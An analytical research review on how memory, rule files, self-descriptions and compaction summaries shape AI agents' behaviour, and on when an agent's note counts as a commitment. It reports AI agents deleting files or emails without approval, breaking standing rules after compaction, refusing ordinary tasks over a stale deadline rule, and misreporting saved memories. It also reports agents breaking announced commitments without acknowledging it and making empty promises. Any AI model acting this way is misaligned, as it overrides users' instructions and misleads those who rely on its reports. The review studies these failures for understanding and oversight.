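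The repetition doesn't by itself show that the stored text caused the later mistakes, because some fixed part of the prompt could also have led the agent to the same wrong diagnosis each time. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before every attempt. The agent now solved two tasks on the first attempt, compared with 7 and 8 attempts in the logs. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, so removing the false diagnoses wasn't enough to solve those tasks.

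The evidence that the reflections did harm thus rests on two tasks, both of which required the agent to examine an object under a lamp. The comparison is also imperfect because the runs with memory came from old logs and the runs without it were new. The paper is also unclear about the original results, since it reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the stuck tasks but counts none of them as solved. Wiping the memory removes everything the agent wrote, so a more precise test would replace only the false diagnosis, with a correct one in some runs and a different false one in others. If the agent then looked for whatever object the reflection named, the text would clearly be guiding it.

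Dixit and colleagues blame the feedback, which indicates that the agent failed but not where. They wrote a program that extracts the failed actions from the log and gives them to the agent before it writes its reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task and included an instruction to name exact objects, which may explain some of the rise. But one of the three solved tasks is informative, because the agent had failed it with its memory wiped and succeeded after the extracted failures apparently led it to stop looking for a lamp in the wrong place.

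GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and current agents are unlikely to confuse a mug with a tomato. Even GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on these tasks. But it solved only two of the tasks, and its average repetition rate was 0.53, compared with 0.64 for the older model. A reflection can name the right object and still give the wrong reason for the failure, an error that is harder to detect than a wrong object. Misleading lessons also appeared in the newer agents that Lee and colleagues studied, including a false rule about when a household task was finished.

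### Rules that outlast the failures behind them

An explanation can also be right when someone writes it down but become irrelevant later. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied this in a personal collection of files that three AI agent tools edited every day. Over six weeks, he recorded 118 failures and responded to 23 with a written rule and 38 with code, such as an automatic check that blocks a faulty edit. He wrote most of these fixes himself and had to approve any change to a rule, so the rules were not simply the agents' accounts of their failures.

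The total amount of rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He then cut it by about a third, and it started growing again. To see whether old fixes still mattered, he recreated five past failures in separate copies of the files and ran each task three times without the fix and three times with it. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
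|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving counts out of date after adding a file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a newer entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleting unsaved work with a risky command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

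Three of the four failures he could test didn't recur, with or without their fixes. But only the reversed-decision case tested whether a written rule was still needed. In that case, the agent read the newest entry first in all six runs, including the three without the rule telling it to. The letter task kept a written ban on the dash in every run and varied only the automatic check.

Three runs are too few to show that a rule has become useless. An agent that still makes the mistake one time in three would avoid it in all three runs about 30% of the time. The original failures also involved other models and tools, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi can't be sure that a newer model is why they didn't recur. The written rule about time estimates apparently didn't help an older model either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated badly in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

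An old rule probably still had an effect in the runs where Sonnet 5.5 declined the task. The files included an instruction to stop and ask before doing nonessential work when a deadline was close. They were copies from earlier dates, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, so deadlines that had already passed looked urgent. It opened the instruction and declined all six runs of the time-estimate task and one run of the task about counts. Every run included the instruction, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect directly. Still, an agent would be unlikely to refuse a request for a time estimate because of a deadline unless its input included an instruction to do so.

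## What happens to behavior when the text is removed, restored or lost?

An agent's behavior can outlast the text that produced it. A rule can also drop out of the model's input while the user still believes the agent has it. Both mismatches develop over time, so an experiment that compares two versions of a note on a single day would miss them.

### Restoring an old self-description

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether undoing an edit to an agent's self-description also undoes the change in its behavior. Tallam originally described the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, as careful and thorough, and instructed it to be open about what it didn't know. In the edited version, Tallam described it as "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" and instructed it to keep caveats to a minimum.

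With the edited version in place, the agent received five scripted messages from a user who wanted fast, confident answers, and it decided which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then put the original description back but left the memories in the store. In each condition, the agent gave advice on five problems with incomplete information, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how well each answer fit the decisive style, from 1 to 7:

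| Description in the agent's input | Without the memories | With the memories |
|---|---|---|
| Original (careful) | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited (decisive) | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The edit raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam restored the original. The *persistence ratio*, which Tallam calls the identity hysteresis ratio, is the share of the shift that survives:

persistence ratio = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

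The judge also scored how well the answers matched the description in place at the time. That score was 7.0 in the other three conditions but 3.6 after the restoration, so someone reading the file would have expected a much more careful agent.

The remaining influence of the edit came from other stored text, the agent's memories, because the model's weights hadn't changed and the original description had been restored. The memories recorded a user repeatedly asking for speed, and an agent that respects such requests may be doing what the user wants. The description still had an effect too. Replacing the decisive description with the careful one lowered the score by 1.6 points with the memories in the store and by 5.0 points without them. With the memories present, the agent's behavior fell between what the careful description called for and what the user had asked for in the memories.

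The experiment doesn't show that the temporary edit was necessary. Tallam didn't test an agent that received the same five messages under the careful description. If that agent had stored the same text, the model's input would have been the same as in the restored condition, and the score should also have been about 5.4. The evidence is also thin, with one model family, five tasks and a model as the judge. Because 7 is the top of the scale, the memories couldn't have raised the score under the decisive description.

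In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of the answer in the control condition. The memories this time were 50 short technical questions and answers, written for the experiment and unrelated to the tasks. When the original description was restored but the memories were kept, the answers were on average 78% and 80% as far from the control as when the description was edited and the memories were present. This distance doesn't show whether the answers became more decisive, and Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the general effect of adding text to the input. Restoring the description and also clearing the memories would give the model the same input as in the control condition, so the edit could have no remaining effect.

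### Copies of a deleted note

Clearing an agent's memory completely can be difficult. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software such as mem0 shows a model its older memories while it writes new ones. A detail can pass from a message into a memory and then into a summary, and deleting the message leaves the later copies in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that users can't assume that removing a source removes its influence and must check copies, summaries and derived rules separately. If a user deletes the note "Prefer short replies" and the agent keeps sending short replies, the agent may have the habit anyway, or an old session summary may still mention that the user likes brevity.

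Text about a different subject can change how an agent handles a task. In a test scenario from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks Claude Opus 4.7 to apply rules that delete old files from a company's storage. Without a stored note, the agent did nothing unsafe in ten runs. In the printed example, it first ran an optional check, found that a court case required the company to keep some of the files, and stopped. With a note from an earlier task, it skipped the check and deleted the files in all ten runs. The earlier task involved deleting a scheduled job, so a person who read only the storage rules would not find the cause. The presence effect here is 100 percentage points, although a case chosen as an illustration is probably stronger than most.

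### How compaction removes text

Rules can also disappear when nobody has tried to delete them. A long session eventually fills the context window, and the software then uses *compaction*, which replaces the conversation with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. After each turn, the software compares the length of the conversation with a limit, often 90% to 95% of the context window.
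2. At the limit, it asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarize the work so far.
3. It starts a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent works until it reaches the limit again. The model then writes the next summary from the previous one and the work done since.

When a summary replaces the conversation, an instruction that appeared only in the conversation is lost from the input unless the model includes it in the summary. If one summary omits it, the next has no source for it unless someone has repeated it in the meantime.

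What happens to a rule therefore depends on where the user put it. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code automatically reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md and the agent's own notes after compaction. It loads some other rule files only when Claude opens a matching file, and their text then becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic warns that compaction replaces this text with a summary, along with the rest of the conversation, so a rule that has to persist belongs in the main file. The user sees a message that the conversation has been compacted, but not the summarizing itself.

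Agents that manage their own notes can lose them in a similar way. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o mini kept a notebook about a user with a favorite cosmetics brand.

The model recorded the brand as a "preferred store", and later named a different brand, which it took from a note about the user's neighbor. After the 24th session, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The model had written all of these notes itself, and it still answered later questions confidently from those that remained.

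### Which instructions survive

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. A model, Claude Sonnet 5, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries kept 81% overall, but the losses were very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
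| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to change or do | 36.8% |

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were missing about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A second, stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 24.5% of all instructions missing, but those same two kinds were still missing much more often than average. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also work out much of what it is building from the files it has already written, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the login code" may exist only in the conversation.

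They also ran agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were specifically told to include constraints that should persist. Part of that rise may be because the models that omitted more rules were also compacted more often, and so wrote more of the late summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. When compaction came at 160,000 tokens, the lowest limit tested, the two GPT models averaged 28 and 15 compactions per run across the benchmarks, respectively, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.6.

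In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses in a controlled test. They wrote 15 instructions, such as to draft emails but never send them, and inserted each into 50 long conversations, giving 750 instances. They did this for ordinary chat, work with tools, and online research. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction.

The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the materials. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models, which reduced about 100,000 tokens to several hundred, and their instructions had little to do with the surrounding conversation. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations. With a summary format that has a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of the instructions in the research setting but 6.7% in chat. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that people had written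 in real software problem reports. Despite these differences, instructions about how to work again fared badly, surviving least often of the five kinds Wang and colleagues tested when averaged over the three settings.

### What agents do without the lost rule

A missing rule matters only if the agent would act differently with it. Wang and colleagues checked this for six of their instructions by letting an agent reply or use tools freely:

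| What the agent read | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full conversation without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full conversation with the instruction near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the conversation with the instruction | 31.8% |
| Summary followed by the instruction | 99.7% |

After compaction, the agent behaved almost as if the user had never given the instruction. Wang and colleagues express this as *effective retention*, the share of the instruction's possible effect that survives:

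effective retention = (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8) ≈ 0.06

These percentages leave out replies the judge found unclear, but the gap between the last two rows stays above 57 points whichever way those replies are counted. The table also shows that having an instruction somewhere in the input isn't always enough to make the agent follow it. The agent complied much more often when the instruction came right after a short summary than when it was about 100,000 tokens back, which fits the drop in compliance that McMillan saw within long coding sessions.

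The same researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 continuations afterward. The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of continuations with unapproved deletions to 13, so restoring the text helped but didn't eliminate the problem. The 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries, so these rates are less precise than they look.

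*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the missing text causes the change. Chen gave seven models rules such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of other work and then a request that would break the rule. The models broke the rule in none of the runs with the full conversation, in 30% after the conversation was compacted into a summary, and in 47% when they had never received a rule. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen added them back to the same summary. Since only the rules changed, the length of the conversation and the loss of other details can't explain the difference.

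The size of the effect depended on what the model would do without the rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things like revealing a customer's Social Security number, because training had already taught the models to refuse most such requests. Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, so the 30% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use.

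In the real coding sessions studied by Salle and colleagues, agents violated 7 of the 24 missing instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Half of the missing instructions never became relevant again, whereas every run in Chen's experiment ended with a request that tested the rule. The comparison is also observational, so even a clear difference would not show that losing an instruction caused the violations, because an agent inclined to ignore an instruction may also be inclined to leave it out of its summary. On ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, when the rule was still in the input.

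Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar task scores whether compaction came early and often or late and rarely, so the scores would have given little warning of any change in behavior.

### Finding the text behind a choice

When a model's weights are fixed, text affects a choice only if the model reads it when making that choice, whichever file or summary the text came from. This explains both Tallam's restored description and Chen's missing rules.

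The text in the input may also come from a different model. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and found that violations depended mostly on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4, though each figure is from only 15 runs. Testing GLM-5.1 only with its own summaries would have been misleading about how it behaves when another model writes them.

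Software can keep important rules in the input by storing them outside the conversation. Chen's version added the original rules back after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in the ordinary compaction test. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect standing instructions from each user message and append the list to the summary, which raised compliance to between 93% and 96%. Both methods still require the software to recognize which sentences are rules.

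Reading a single file, such as CLAUDE.md, can't show which text the model had. Claude Code has a command that lists the rule and memory files in the current context, but the list doesn't show what a summary left out. To find out why an agent emailed an outsider, a developer would need a saved copy of the complete input from just before the agent sent the message. The developer could then remove or restore one passage at a time and rerun the choice, as Chen did with the summaries.

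## When can such text be treated as a commitment?

Someone who depends on an agent can take the note "I always run the tests before I report a task as done" as a forecast, a cause or an obligation. The forecast is accurate if the agent runs the tests. The note is a cause if it makes the agent run them, and an obligation if it entitles a particular party to complain when the agent doesn't.

Treating an agent's note about what it will do as a forecast requires the least. If the same cause produces both the note and the behavior, the note can be accurate, and other people can plan around it, even though it has no effect on what the agent does. A note can also change what the agent does and still be a poor forecast. An obligation can exist even when the note neither predicts nor changes behavior, just as someone who borrows money and never means to repay it still owes the money.

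Philosophers of action mostly use "commitment" for something that shapes a person's later conduct, while researchers who design multi-agent systems mostly use it for something that one party owes another. A note that has no effect on an agent's behavior can be a commitment in the second sense but not in the first.

### A plan that holds against temptation

*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 2009) describes how people settle on partial plans in advance, fill in the details later and carry the plans out when the time comes. This lets them organize their own activities and coordinate with others, but only if they don't keep reconsidering their plans.

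Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* builds on Bratman's account. Suppose someone judges in the morning that he should work that evening, but expects to want to do something else by then. He can decide now to work, partly to defeat that later desire. Holton calls such an intention a *resolution*, and he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. A man who thinks he should give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent, whereas one who keeps vowing to stop and keeps giving in is weak-willed.

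Dropping a resolution is not always unreasonable. If someone resolves for a trivial reason to go two days without water and becomes desperately thirsty after one, sticking to the resolution would be mere stubbornness. Holton also allows people to drop a resolution when they come to believe that its premise was false, unless temptation produced that belief. An agent that skips the tests because "this change is too small to break anything" might have a good reason or only an excuse, and we can't tell which from its explanation.

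A note that makes no difference in any tempting situation isn't a resolution in this sense, because a resolution is supposed to affect what one does when tempted. The note may still describe a resolution. If a trained habit keeps the model testing under pressure from an impatient user, the habit serves as the resolution and the note describes it. A single lapse is little evidence either way, since weak-willed people have resolutions too.

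In a later book, Holton adds that a resolution includes a further intention not to be deflected from the original one. *Reconsidering Resolutions*, a 2016 article, objects that the further intention is just as open to temptation as the original. The objection seems at least as strong for written notes. A developer could add "Never reconsider this rule" below the rule about tests, but both sentences are text in the same input, and whatever leads the model to disregard one may lead it to disregard the other.

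### A debt to someone else

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation between parties:

c = C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, under the rules of a group G that also settles disputes. For the note about tests, x might be the agent, y a partner team that uses its code, G the marketplace through which they deal with each other, and p the condition that the agent runs the tests before each report. Whether p holds depends on what happened, not on what the agent believed or intended. Singh holds that such a commitment can't be reduced to anything inside the debtor.

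Singh's later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats because some passengers usually miss the flight. Singh points out that the airline is committed to every ticketed passenger, though it can't have the goal of seating them all. If more than 100 turn up, it compensates those left behind.

On this view, a note can record a real obligation without affecting the agent, and it can also govern everything the agent does without creating an obligation. Singh distinguishes a commitment, which is public, from a policy, which is a party's private way of deciding how to act. A merchant who offers a cello string for a certain price is committed to supplying it once the customer pays. Whether the merchant sends the oldest string in stock is a matter of policy, and the customer has no claim about it.

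An agent takes on a commitment of this kind through what it communicates to others. "I always run the tests" in a memory file that only the agent reads is therefore a policy rather than a commitment. If the agent sends the same sentence to a partner team, the sentence may become a commitment, depending on the conventions between them. In Singh's example, a price quoted in a shop is an offer to sell at that price, while a price quoted on a stock exchange only reports the last known trade. No such convention yet settles whether an agent's self-description counts as a commitment, so a partner who wants a promise should ask for one explicitly.

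Rules written by people work differently. Singh treats an instruction as presupposing that the hearer is committed to following it. A developer who writes "Run the tests before committing" in AGENTS.md might therefore claim that the agent owes it to her to run them. A stranger who finds the file in a public project has no such claim, but he may still use the file to predict what the agent will do.

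### When relying on a note pays

Suppose a partner team can release an agent's code without testing it again. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team gains 3 if the agent ran the tests, because it saves the work, and loses 5 if the agent didn't, because it has to repair a faulty release. Testing the code itself leaves the team at 0. If p is now the chance that the agent ran the tests, relying on it is worth on average:

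3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5

Relying pays when p is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

Agent D runs the tests in 90% of tasks with or without its note, so relying on D gains the team 2.2 per task either way. Agent E runs them in 70% of tasks with its note and 40% without it. Relying on E gains the team 0.6 per task with the note and loses 1.8 without it. Without the note, the team would do better to run the tests itself, so E's note is worth 0.6 per task. The team still gains more by relying on D, even though D's note doesn't change how often it runs the tests.

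An obligation can make reliance worthwhile without changing p. If the company that operates the agent pays the team 3 for each failure, the team loses only 2 per failure. Relying is then worthwhile when 3p is greater than 2(1 − p), so p only has to exceed 40%. This works only if the debtor can pay. An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so the promise has to bind its operator too.

### Why the average can mislead

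Averages over all tasks hide what happens when the agent has a reason to break its policy. Suppose that in one task out of five the tests take forty minutes and a user is waiting for the result:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks, no note | Ordinary tasks, note | Tempting tasks, no note | Tempting tasks, note | All tasks, no note | All tasks, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
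| E | 45% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

If the team knows that a task is tempting, it should use the figures for tempting tasks. Relying on D then loses 1 per task, while relying on E still gains 0.6. If the team can't tell which tasks are tempting, it should use the average for the tasks it sends. D falls below the 62.5% threshold once more than three quarters of those tasks are tempting. People also tend to ask for commitments because of the tempting cases, since an agent with no reason to skip the tests will probably run them anyway.

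The *binding value* of a note is the difference it makes under temptation. With K for the event that the agent keeps the policy:

binding value = P(K | do(note), temptation) − P(K | do(no note), temptation)

This is the presence effect in tempting tasks. D's note has a binding value of 0 and E's has a binding value of 50 points. A placebo text would show how much of E's 50 points comes from the note's content.

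An agent is safe to rely on if it tests in enough tempting tasks, whether or not its note has a high binding value. A note that raises testing in such tasks from 0% to 50% has as high a binding value as E's, but the agent still falls short of the threshold. An agent that tests in 90% of tempting tasks without any note is safe to rely on. The binding value shows whether the team is depending on the note or on the model, and so which one it has to protect from changes.

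### Announcements that models abandon when it pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games from economics, in which the models could often gain by breaking their word. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. With three players, each token contributed returns only half a token to its contributor, so a player ends up with the most by keeping all five, whatever the others do.

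Each model read the rules, a statement of what it had "publicly announced" and a summary of what the other players had announced, then chose its action privately. The models deviated from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

To judge how bad this is, we can compare it with an agent that ignores its own announcements. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. The researchers tested every possible announcement, so such an agent would match its announcement by chance in half of the scenarios in the two-action games and a sixth in the six-action games. On average, it would deviate in 66.7% of scenarios. GPT-5-mini also deviated in 66.7%, with the expected rates of one half in each two-action game and five sixths in each six-action game, so its announcements apparently did not bind it at all.

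Qwen3-30B deviated much less often than that, so the announcement must have influenced its choices. It may have treated the announcement as a commitment, or just repeated a number from the prompt. An announcement can also have the opposite effect. In a game where players choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse of what it had announced in every scenario with three or four players.

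The setup encouraged deviation. The prompt told the models to maximize their payout, making an announcement cost nothing, and each game had only one round, so a player had no reputation to protect. Many deviations also hurt nobody. On average, models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when their gain harmed it.

The researchers also wrote the announcements, so the models weren't breaking promises they had chosen to make. Shi and colleagues expect models would break their own promises too, but they didn't test this. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on cities' latitudes, Gemma 3 kept to a visible answer much more often when the prompt presented it as the model's own. But the game prompts also presented the announcements as the model's own, and most models still broke them more than half the time.

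Partners would get little warning of a deviation. GPT-5.1 rated how openly the models acknowledged the change in their reasoning across 20,428 deviations. For most models, most ratings were low, meaning the model either didn't mention its announcement or mentioned it without admitting to a deviation. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the low ratings don't show that the models were unaware they were deviating.

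### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent can also promise a later action that nothing in its tools or software can carry out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *empty commitment*. For example, if a chatbot without a scheduler replies "I'll remind you tomorrow," it won't send the reminder, because the model won't run again until the user writes.

In one study, models received 293 requests, such as to send a summary the next morning or report when a job finishes. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run again. They failed in 45.9% of their responses, making an empty promise in 37.2% and claiming to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was only 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. It also scored all the responses,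 including its own. Two people who checked a sample found that it was too quick to call a reply an empty promise. If every such disagreement were its mistake, the figure for the four small models would still be 31.5%.

Requests to remember something for next time failed most often, in 82.0% of the small models' responses when they had no tools. This matters especially for standing policies, because when an agent without a memory store replies "I'll remember to use pnpm," the user leaves believing that a note exists. Even with a memory tool, the models claimed in 10.4% of responses to have saved a preference without calling the tool. To find out whether the agent has a policy, a user needs to check the store rather than rely on the reply.

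Text from the developer changed what the models promised. When the researchers added a short paragraph of facts, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message, the failure rate without tools fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. This kind of paragraph made no difference when the models had a scheduler. Direct instructions cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but with a scheduler they also made the models refuse requests they could have carried out more often, by 8.8 points.

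For Singh, an agent that promises a reminder it cannot send can still have an obligation, just as an overbooked airline owes something to its 101st passenger. For Holton, the agent has no resolution that could hold, because no version of it will be running when the reminder is due. A partner who only cares about getting the reminder should put the chance of receiving it at zero.

### Who may cancel the promise

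A debt also needs rules about who can cancel it. Singh lets the creditor or the group release the debtor, while the debtor can cancel only as the group's rules allow. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models respect such rules in a simulated workplace chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Later, someone cancels the request. Only Alice, someone she has named or someone authorized by company policy can release the assistant. A manager's rank alone isn't enough, although the researchers left out most manager cases that had no written policy because the right answer was unclear.

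Models made two opposite errors. Small ones often carried out promises that no longer held. After Alice herself canceled, Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs, even though it typically acknowledged the cancellation when it came. Larger models let the wrong people cancel. When a colleague without authority told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. (Some of these models also dropped promises that nobody had canceled, in 31% and 17% of runs respectively.)

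A paragraph of policy about who may cancel a promise made the larger models much less likely to drop one without checking. Across all messages from people or bots without authority, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of doing so fell from 28% to 1%, and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 64% to 21%. The paragraph did little for the small models, which needed a record of what had happened. The researchers showed the models a list of open promises after every message, with or without a line recording any valid release. Adding that line cut the share of canceled promises that Gemma 4 12B carried out from 74% to 32%. The rest of the list was the same, so the content of that line caused the drop.

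Gemma carried out 53% of canceled promises when it had no list, and a larger share when it had a list that still showed the promise to Alice as open. An out-of-date note can therefore change an agent's behavior and make it less reliable.

Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own ledger of promises. With the ledger, Gemma carried out 4% of canceled promises, down from 53%, and Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6%, down from 67%. But without the policy paragraph, the models also recorded 42% to 85% of cancellations by people who had no authority to cancel, and then acted on them. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of all cases correctly with the policy alone, 43% with the ledger alone and 83% with both. The agents mostly acted on what they had written, even when it was wrong, but the ledger came with new tools and instructions, so the text of its entries may not account for the whole improvement.

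Treating an agent's note as a promise is a problem if any colleague can cancel it with a casual message. A partner team that relies on "I always run the tests" should then estimate p from runs that include such messages.

### What changing people's intentions does

Researchers who study people have long had to distinguish predicting behavior from changing it. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they later do. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, give a lower figure of 0.42 across 465 studies, and 0.22 in studies that took past behavior into account. Intentions therefore predict behavior in large part because people tend to intend what they already do.

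In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, to measure the effect on behavior. Average intentions were 0.66 standard deviations stronger than in the comparison groups (d = 0.66), but behavior differed by only 0.36. If behavior follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that about 64% of the people with strengthened intentions did better than the average person in the comparison group, where 50% would if there were no effect. Sheeran and Webb conclude in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well a factor predicts behavior doesn't show how much changing that factor will change behavior. In a recent review, Conner and Norman conclude that medium-sized changes in intentions produce small changes in behavior.

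Even the 0.36 may not be entirely due to intentions, since a program that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how. Experiments on notes have an advantage here because an experimenter can change one sentence and nothing else.

More specific plans have larger effects. An *if-then plan* names a situation and the action to take in it, such as "If it is seven on a weekday morning, I will go for a run." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) found an average effect size of 0.65 on whether people reached their goals, across 94 tests. In a larger set of 642 tests, the effect was between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan.

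"If I am about to report a task as done, I run the tests first" might therefore constrain an agent's behavior more than "I am careful about testing." The results from people make this worth trying but can't show that it works for agents. People may need if-then plans because they fail to notice the right moment or forget what they meant to do, whereas an agent's software can insert the rule when it applies. The best system in *Decision Context* did this, but the study didn't isolate the effect of timing.

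### Relying on words or on a record

A language model may itself have to decide whether to rely on a promise. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*Words or Deeds?*, 2026) tested how well eight models judge what people say they will do. In an earlier experiment, 42 people had played repeated games against AI agents and could talk with the agent before each choice to cooperate or not. The models predicted those choices from the players' past decisions, the conversations or both.

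Past decisions alone predicted players' choices well, and adding the conversations brought no detectable improvement. The models gave players' statements too much weight. When players announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models' average estimate of that chance was 13% without the conversation and 69% with it.

In the invented example, that error would lead the partner team to rely on the promise, because the estimate of 69% is above the 62.5% threshold. At the true rate of 40%, the team would lose 1.8 each time. The players were people and the predictors were open-weight models that didn't reason first, so the figures may not carry over to agents that judge one another. Still, they suggest giving more weight to an agent's record than to its assurances.

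### Tests before relying on a note

The easiest tests don't require running the agent. A partner can check whether the agent has the tools and permissions to do what the note says and will be running when the time comes. The partner should also find out who may cancel the promise, who must compensate the partner if the agent breaks it, and whether the agent or its operator has made the promise to the partner at all. A note that fails these tests may still help the partner predict what the agent will do, but the partner can't hold anyone responsible if the agent does something else.

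The partner should next measure how often the agent keeps the policy when breaking it would save time or please a user, counting from the record of commands. The closer the rate is to the threshold of 62.5%, the more runs are needed. If an agent keeps its policy in 18 of 20 runs, its true rate is very probably above the threshold. With an observed rate of 70%, it would take about 145 runs to support the same conclusion.

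The partner should then repeat some of those runs without the note to estimate its binding value. If that value is near zero, as with agent D, the partner is relying on the model's habits and should retest whenever the operator changes the model. If other people can edit the file, the partner should also measure the reversal effect.

If the binding value is high, the note has to be in the model's input when temptation arises. Let q be the chance that it is. Agent E tests in 70% of tempting tasks with the note and 20% without it, so its overall rate in those tasks is:

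0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q

This is above 62.5% only if q is above 85%. Compaction could easily push q below 85% if the note exists only in the conversation. An agent with permission to edit its notes could also do this by rewriting the rule when the tests become inconvenient. The partner should either ask the operator to lock the note or run the tests with the agent's editing permission switched on.
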